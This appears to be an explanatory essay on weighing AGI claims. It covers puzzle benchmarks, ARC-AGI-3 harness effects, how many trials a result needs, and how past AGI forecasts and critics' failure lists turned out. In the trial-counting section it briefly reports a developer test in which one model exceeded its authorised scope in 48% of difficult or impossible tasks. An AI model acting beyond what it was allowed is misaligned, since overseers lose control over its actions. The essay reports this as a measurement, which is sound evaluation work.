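A model that gets one move in 100 wrong solves most five-disk towers and almost no nine-disk ones. Its method and error rate per move stay the same, even though its accuracy seems to collapse.

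In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy beyond a certain size. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the problem is not limited to the models Apple tested. Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse is a sign of shallow rules of thumb. But the formula behind the table above, which they also give, predicts a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model with the right method. They also define the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point.

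A constant rate of small errors can't fully explain the failures, because it would put the first mistake at about the same move however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so its error rate probably rose with the size of the puzzle. To test whether random token selection was the cause, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token. It did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18.2% of attempts. This rules out random selection as the cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can itself be wrong.

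Apple's paper is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves that each depended on the last, but poor evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

### One model, two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a model receives each frame of a game as text and chooses an action. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

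In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. With both settings on, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

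This was a good objection, because OpenAI named the obstacle and showed what happened without it. But OpenAI had run the comparison itself, and when Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on its Semi-Private games. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

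| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When both harnesses are run at high effort, the gap is 45 points. Effort level made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, but in the Standard harness Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. One possible reason is that the model's private reasoning is lost after every move, which doesn't affect a model that does none. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

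ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard score measures how a model does with the same minimal interface that every company's model gets, where it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter score measures how the model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

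The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers did not lose their reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness is also closer to the product that customers use. The Standard result still reveals a weakness, since a system that took this loss into account could have written better notes.

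Both scores in a comparison have to come from the same harness, whichever one a writer prefers. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement over Sol.

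The human scores should be read with the same care. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right because the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who finished it, which excludes those who gave up. If OpenAI's estimate is right and also holds for the Semi-Private games, Astra beat the average tester even in the Standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but others can check its estimate against the logs.

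ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so neither of Astra's scores does. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing a set of small games with fixed rules can show that a system falls short of that standard, but a high score isn't enough to show that the system meets it.

### Other grounds for an objection

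A failure test can be contested if its prompt sets a harder task than the scoring requires. Lawsen points out that Apple's Blocks World prompt instructed models to find the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding the shortest sequence can take an enormous search, even when finding one that works is easy. A model that followed the instruction might therefore have spent its effort on a requirement that wasn't scored. Apple's revised paper omits the word "minimum" from the prompt. Researchers can run both versions of a prompt to find out how much the wording matters.

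A test's result can depend entirely on whether the model may use tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests models on problems built from a hidden formula with many small logical terms. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) The model sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. It must work out what each known term contributes to each row, which takes thousands of trivial steps when there are 255 known terms. At that size, without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in one of 100 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. When they could write and run code, Sol was right in 44 of 50 attempts and Opus in 49 of 50. Server errors caused four of Sol's six failures.

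Smaller models gained a lot from tools too, and the gain came from running the code. In one experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two small models solve a step with code, then switched off execution but left the working program in view. On the next step both models were right less than 1% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a calculus exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is reasonable for a study of unaided reasoning. They also question whether a model that can't perform the steps itself could write complex code. But on the logic problems, at least, models that almost never got the answer by hand got it nearly every time by writing a program. A test meant to refute a claim about a product should allow the tools that come with it, and the human group may then need tools too. ARC Prize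 also ran Astra with the ability to write its own maze-solvers and planners, but treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools because the human testers had no such help.

Critics often test an older or cheaper model than the one in the claim. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints part of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion adjustable values. The model plays correctly for 22 moves, then illegally puts disk 5 on disk 3, makes more invalid moves and announces after 63 moves that it has finished, though the solution takes 127. The transcript is a clear example of a model losing track of the puzzle's state, but it is very weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger. None of the puzzle studies here tested Astra, so they can't refute Brockman's claim about it, but they do count against the same claim about the models they tested.

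People on either side can pick transcripts that suit them. Lawsen relied on a single transcript, taken from a replication on Twitter, to suggest that models chose to cut their answers short. That transcript shows that this happened at least once, but not that it explains Apple's results. Researchers can also select evidence less obviously, by discarding answers. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format. This avoids penalising a model for a misplaced bracket, but it could also hide attempts in which the model's output became incoherent.

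Marking software also has errors, some of which favour the model. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the opposite colour. The checking procedure that Utsho and colleagues print requires only that the square in between is occupied, so it would accept a jump over a piece of the same colour.

Contamination normally makes a model look better than it is, so it is more useful for contesting a success than a failure. Shojaee and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, but the models did worse. A likely explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data, though Shojaee and colleagues don't claim to have proved it.

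A publicised failure creates the same problem later. Once newspapers have written about the Tower of Hanoi, a developer can train the next model on it. As with tic-tac-toe, a tester can get round this by shuffling the labels on the disks, starting from an unusual position or switching to a related puzzle. If the new model solves the standard version but fails the others, the developer probably trained it only on that version. Utsho and colleagues found that better performance on one family of puzzles didn't carry over to others, so it is worth testing related puzzles too.

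Finally, many failure tests include no people. Apple didn't measure how many adults could write out 255 moves without an error, and the figure may be low. People who play with real disks can see the position and can't put a disk where it doesn't fit. Apple could still compare the models with one another without a human group, but its results don't show that the models were worse than ordinary adults.

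### How many trials are enough?

A clean record may only mean that the test was short. By the formula for chess moves, a model with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

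The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that plays thirty games of chess without breaking the rules could therefore still break them in one game out of ten. A developer's figures call for the same caution. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. If that 0% came from 30 trials, it would be encouraging, but it would take about 300 trials without a failure to show that the true rate was below 1%.

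The rule also works in reverse, for a model that never succeeds. A score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11% in Apple's study, which made 25 attempts per size, and up to 26% in the replication, which made ten. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is more convincing than a single score of zero because it shows up at several sizes and in several models.

Detecting small differences between models takes even more trials. In Rada and Lisý's tic-tac-toe test, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none of its 100 games and GPT-5.4 lost four. If the two models were equally good, all four losses would fall on the same one about one time in eight, so this result isn't enough to be sure that Gemini is better.

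None of this holds if the trials repeat one another. A model that always picks its most probable token will normally play the same game every time against an opponent that never varies, so 30 such games provide no more evidence than one.

### A test to agree on in advance

Most of these objections are hard to judge after the result is known, because each side can see which answer it needs. They would be much easier to settle before anyone runs the model. A critic and a developer could agree to the following:

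1. Both sides write down the claim, the definition of AGI it uses if it is about AGI, and the result that would refute it.
2. They name the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the output limit and the harness. The developer proposes any special settings now, and can't ask for others once the scores are in.
3. A program generates new puzzles after the model's release. An ordinary solver confirms that each has a solution and that the answer fits within the output limit.
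4. They fix the number of trials, so that nobody can stop at a convenient moment. Suppose they run 200 and allow up to five failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% only about 6% of the time.
5. The model attempts the puzzles with its usual tools and again without them, and the organisers report the scores separately.
6. Adults chosen without regard to skill attempt the same puzzles with the same information and comparable aids. Their results set the pass mark, so the allowance of five failures applies only if people turn out to fail about 1% of the time.
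7. The organisers publish every transcript, including badly formatted ones, along with the marking program, which they have first tried on deliberately wrong answers.

Publishing the transcripts reveals the puzzles, so a second test needs new ones from the same program. It should also include a related kind of puzzle that neither side has publicised, in case the developer has trained the next model on the original kind.

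Critics most often leave out the human group, but including one needn't cost much. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. At those rates, 200 human attempts would cost between $2,600 and $3,600. ARC Prize spent $26,100 on the run in which Astra scored 62.7%.

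## How have past AGI predictions and past lists of failures turned out?

Predictions that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 failed, and several narrower predictions about AI came true late. Critics were more accurate about timing, but most of the specific AI mistakes they publicised disappeared within about three years, including some they had offered as evidence that the field needed a different approach.

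Both sides can be scored by comparing what they predicted, and by what date, with what happened. Many famous remarks can't be scored because the speaker gave no date or said only that something "may" happen.

### Dates that have passed

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (HeraldLIVE, 2024) quotes him from the same interview as saying "probably next year, within two years", which would extend the deadline to April 2026. By either date, the best models still couldn't build up skills on the job as an ordinary employee does. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* rates the prediction "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

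As the first deadline approached, Musk told xAI staff that AGI might come in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). He had also said in 2025 that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure", a prediction that expires on 31 December 2026. His November post announcing superintelligence didn't name a system that meets that definition.

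Altman's predictions are harder to score. Late in 2024 an interviewer asked what he was excited about in 2025, and he answered "AGI". Futurism (2024) took this as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2025, but he could have been excited about working on it without expecting to finish that year. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, described this as a bold prediction that had not come true. The prediction was half right at best, since programmers took up coding agents quickly but agents for errands such as booking travel struggled to find users.

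OpenAI's fans made bolder claims than Altman did. In January 2025 some of them took employees' hints about o3 to mean that the company already had AGI, and Altman told them to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). Earlier, in March 2023, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that he had heard OpenAI expected GPT-5 to finish training that December and to achieve AGI. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

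By August 2026 Altman was saying that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he was talking about how fast AI would disrupt businesses, and he didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers wrong. His own dates for AGI have not passed. He has predicted it by 2030, according to TechSpot (2026), and during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

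Amodei made a more precise prediction in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked this after seven months, charitably counting only code at Anthropic. It estimated, partly from private conversations with staff, that AI wrote about half of the code the company merged, though some teams were near 90%. Amodei had meanwhile called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified that to "many teams" when his interviewer followed up.

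Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, was more than 80%. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested that the share across all programming might well exceed 90%, but gave no data. The share rose, as Amodei predicted, but more slowly than he expected.

A miss like this is only modest evidence against a forecaster. Redwood Research reads Amodei's wording as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. A sceptic who put the chance of a miss at 80% gave the actual outcome about 2.3 times as much probability (0.8 ÷ 0.35). That is a reason to trust the sceptic more on the next forecast, but not to ignore Amodei.

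The table adds some less famous predictions, most of them from Taylor, and includes sceptics.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Taelin, 2024: AGI, defined as proving theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Aidan McLau, 2024: 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Missed, but Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis 11 months later |
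| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025: models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met, if succeeding at half of such tasks is enough |
| Marcus, 2025: no system does more than four of his and Brundage's ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Taylor, 2023: models will still fail an easy variant of a word puzzle she set | 2025 | Wrong, by her own account |

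Taylor found that most of the predictions she collected about 2025 overestimated AI. She calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect fast progress. Her list therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, makes unusually many numerical predictions. In it, a fictional company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

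The grade measures how fast events moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning that they kept up. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April and $500 billion in October. The scenario had a company reaching $500 billion in June, so growth that was predicted to take two months took six, a pace of about a third. Averaged across categories, the pace was about 65%. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power. The group later put the overall pace closer to 75%.

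Some of the scenario's forecasts were too high and others too low. Its forecast for mid-2025 was that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

The group reports two grades for its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path through its forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error. The second grade is fairer because readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve.

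Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace turns the grade into dates. In the scenario, the run from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those waits become about 32 and 51 months, so the run would last from December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, it would last from August 2027 to December 2028. AI Futures Project preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before.

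This calculation assumes that progress in 2025 predicts the pace of the later, much stranger part of the scenario, and nobody has been able to check that assumption. The title also misled many readers about what the writers believed. According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, Kokotajlo has said that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

### What happened to the failure lists

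In January 2020, Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, listed easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, the model gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". GPT-3 came out later that year and fixed many of these errors. Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) then listed new ones. In the best-known example, GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it.

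In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave both sets of prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted between five and seven correct answers to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half out of six for those that the original GPT-3 had failed. He predicted that larger models would keep fixing whatever failures Marcus found, usually within a year or two.

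In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by rerunning their whole list. They counted 40 successes in 80 tests, or 50%, compared with 71 in 157, or 45%, in 2020. Some answers got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

Davis and Marcus also found a flaw in Alexander's method. He reran only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. If a model has a 50% chance of getting any prompt right and never improves, someone who reruns six of its failures will still see four or more correct answers about a third of the time. Davis and Marcus's own result is also imprecise. Given their sample sizes, the true change could be anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise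 of about 18.

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a user tried all 15 prompts from Alexander's essay and reported that the model got every one right. A model with a 50% chance of getting each prompt right would do that about once in 33,000 tries. The oldest mistakes had lasted just over three years and the newer ones about two and a half.

### Does fixing an example fix the problem?

Marcus had already answered this in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (June 2022). He accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but argued that the important question is whether the general kind of failure persists. He added that developers might have trained on his published examples, and that a system that had memorised them would still lack a model of the world.

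This is a good reply in principle, and it can be tested, because if it is right, models should still fail on new examples of the same kind. Later models mostly succeeded on new examples of the questions GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander had tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's to rule out memorised answers, and a user who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 found it did just as well. Taylor's puzzle is a better test, because she predicted in 2023 that developers would fix her exact prompt but not easy variations of it. She now says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

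The record on image generation is more mixed. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader, Vitor, $100 that by June 2025 an image model could draw scenes such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Vitor thought truly solving this might be as hard as AI itself. The model would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if it produced a fully correct picture for at least three of the prompts.

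| Date | Best model | Prompts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he won, so the critics were wrong to think such problems would persist. But the problems took longer to disappear than the "few months" of research he had originally expected, and he had wrongly declared victory in September 2022.

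Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet and then gave GPT-4o a new scene with five characters, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. The extra details in the new scene probably don't explain the failures. If a model drew each odd detail correctly 95% of the time, it would have a nearly even chance of getting five three-detail pictures right in a row, as GPT-4o did, but only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing a six-detail picture four times in a row.

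Marcus had therefore found a real weakness. It isn't clear that memorisation was the cause, because GPT-4o also correctly drew another of his scenes, in which a scientist in a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Like the scenes in the bet, it combines normal things in an odd way. A five-legged dog may be harder to draw because it conflicts with nearly every picture of a dog in the training data. GPT-4o also failed on Alexander's own follow-up scene, a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

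The record is similarly mixed for board games and counting. Gemini 3.1 Pro played tic-tac-toe perfectly even when Rada and Lisý disguised the game, but in January 2026 a reasoning version of GPT-5.2 still labeled a string with an odd number of parentheses as balanced. In the summer of 2025, Marcus included illegal chess moves in a list of basic failures, which he reprints in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. A year later, the leading models made illegal moves less than once in 100 moves, but still did so in a noticeable share of games.

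Marcus's reply is therefore partly right. Fixing an example has usually fixed similar ones, but not every failure that fits under "compositionality" or "world models". Those headings are so broad that some failure will always fit them. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of GPT-4's failures within a day. A model that answered 95% of hard questions correctly would get about ten of 200 wrong, so they could have won against a very good model. In 2025 he predicted that counterexamples evident "even to a teenager" would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He could make that prediction much more informative by saying how many prompts he would need to try.

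His forecasts about the industry have a mixed record too. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that simply adding data and chips had failed to produce AGI, and developers had indeed begun to rely on reasoning training as well. But in February 2025 he also described their progress as "mild improvements". The longest time horizon in METR's series was then about an hour, and it reached at least 16 hours in little more than a year. He also told readers to expect a major market correction, "possibly soon". He gave no date, so the forecast can't be marked wrong, but nineteen months later investors valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion.

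### Forecasters who expected too little

Specialists have erred in the opposite direction from Musk. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on past questions). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) compared the panel's expectations with recent results and concluded that benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The superforecasters who gave only a 10% chance of another Clay problem being solved by the end of 2026 seem to have made the same mistake, although Clay has not yet accepted the Riemann proof.

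Other forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, made both errors in its predictions for 2025. Respondents to a survey cited by AI Futures Project did too. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best was 81%, and they predicted about half of the leading companies' actual revenue. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, no single adjustment would correct every forecast.

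### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts of AGI range from 2028 to after 2100. All of those in the table were made before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Each date is a median, the point by which the forecaster or typical respondent gives a 50% chance of AGI.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test and exam-style tests and learns a classic video game | None | August 2028 |
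| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | None | 2029 |
| Eli Lifland, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | None | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
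| AI Impacts survey of researchers, late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Same as the superforecasters | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Counts what is feasible, not what employers adopt | 2116 |

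Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts. About 1,800 to 1,900 people had answered each of its questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

Predicted dates depend heavily on the question, even when they come from the same group or person. The AI Impacts respondents put "every task" 69 years before "every occupation", although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Different beliefs about AI can't explain that gap, since both questions went to one group of researchers, with each person seeing only one version. Taylor records that in 2025 Lifland used a single model to predict an automated coder in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034.

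Forecasters disagree less when they answer the same question. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by a few years on automated coding, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters differ by three years. Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore probably comes from differing definitions. A system could pass Metaculus's weaker tests in 2028 and still need two decades to beat excellent professionals at every office job.

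Conditions matter as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median only if that happens. For someone who holds both views,

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so 2050 is not yet an even bet, and the unconditional median is later. It also takes time for most members of a panel to agree that something exists, which could push the date back further.

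In another survey, reported in 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is often cited against early dates for AGI, but respondents were not asked for a date. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 if they also expected a new method soon.

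### How much to discount each side

Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait gives a rough correction factor for predictions that came true late. Amodei allowed up to six months, but after 14 months Anthropic's share of AI-written code was still only "more than 80%", so his predicted wait was too short by a factor of at least two. Progress ran at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, which gives a factor of about 1.5. McLau's prediction took nearly twice as long as he allowed, and it came true through another company's model with an expert's help.

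A reader who has only a developer's date should therefore at least double the wait. Doing so for Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 gives roughly early 2029. Doubling is probably not enough for AGI itself, because the factor comes mostly from predictions that eventually came true or nearly did. Musk's 20-month forecast is still unfulfilled after more than 31 months, and nobody knows how much longer it will take. Forecasts that extend a measured trend to a specific test, like Schrittwieser's, need a smaller correction.

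Critics' examples of failures deserve less weight when someone presents them as permanent. Models initially failed all 15 of the text prompts that Alexander collected and all five of the pictures in his bet, but succeeded at all of them within about three years. These examples were few and famous, so developers had more reason to fix them than most. Even so, a new puzzle that today's best model fails is very weak evidence about what models will be able to do in 2030.

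Fixing these failures doesn't show that the developers' dates were right, though. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and said that AGI wouldn't necessarily be near even if it did. The blunders were fixed despite his doubts, but he was right that this wouldn't show AGI was near. Failures that have persisted through several generations of models should be discounted least. The main one is that a model doesn't keep what it learns on the job. In 2025, Sutskever estimated that AI would need another five to twenty years to learn as well as a person.
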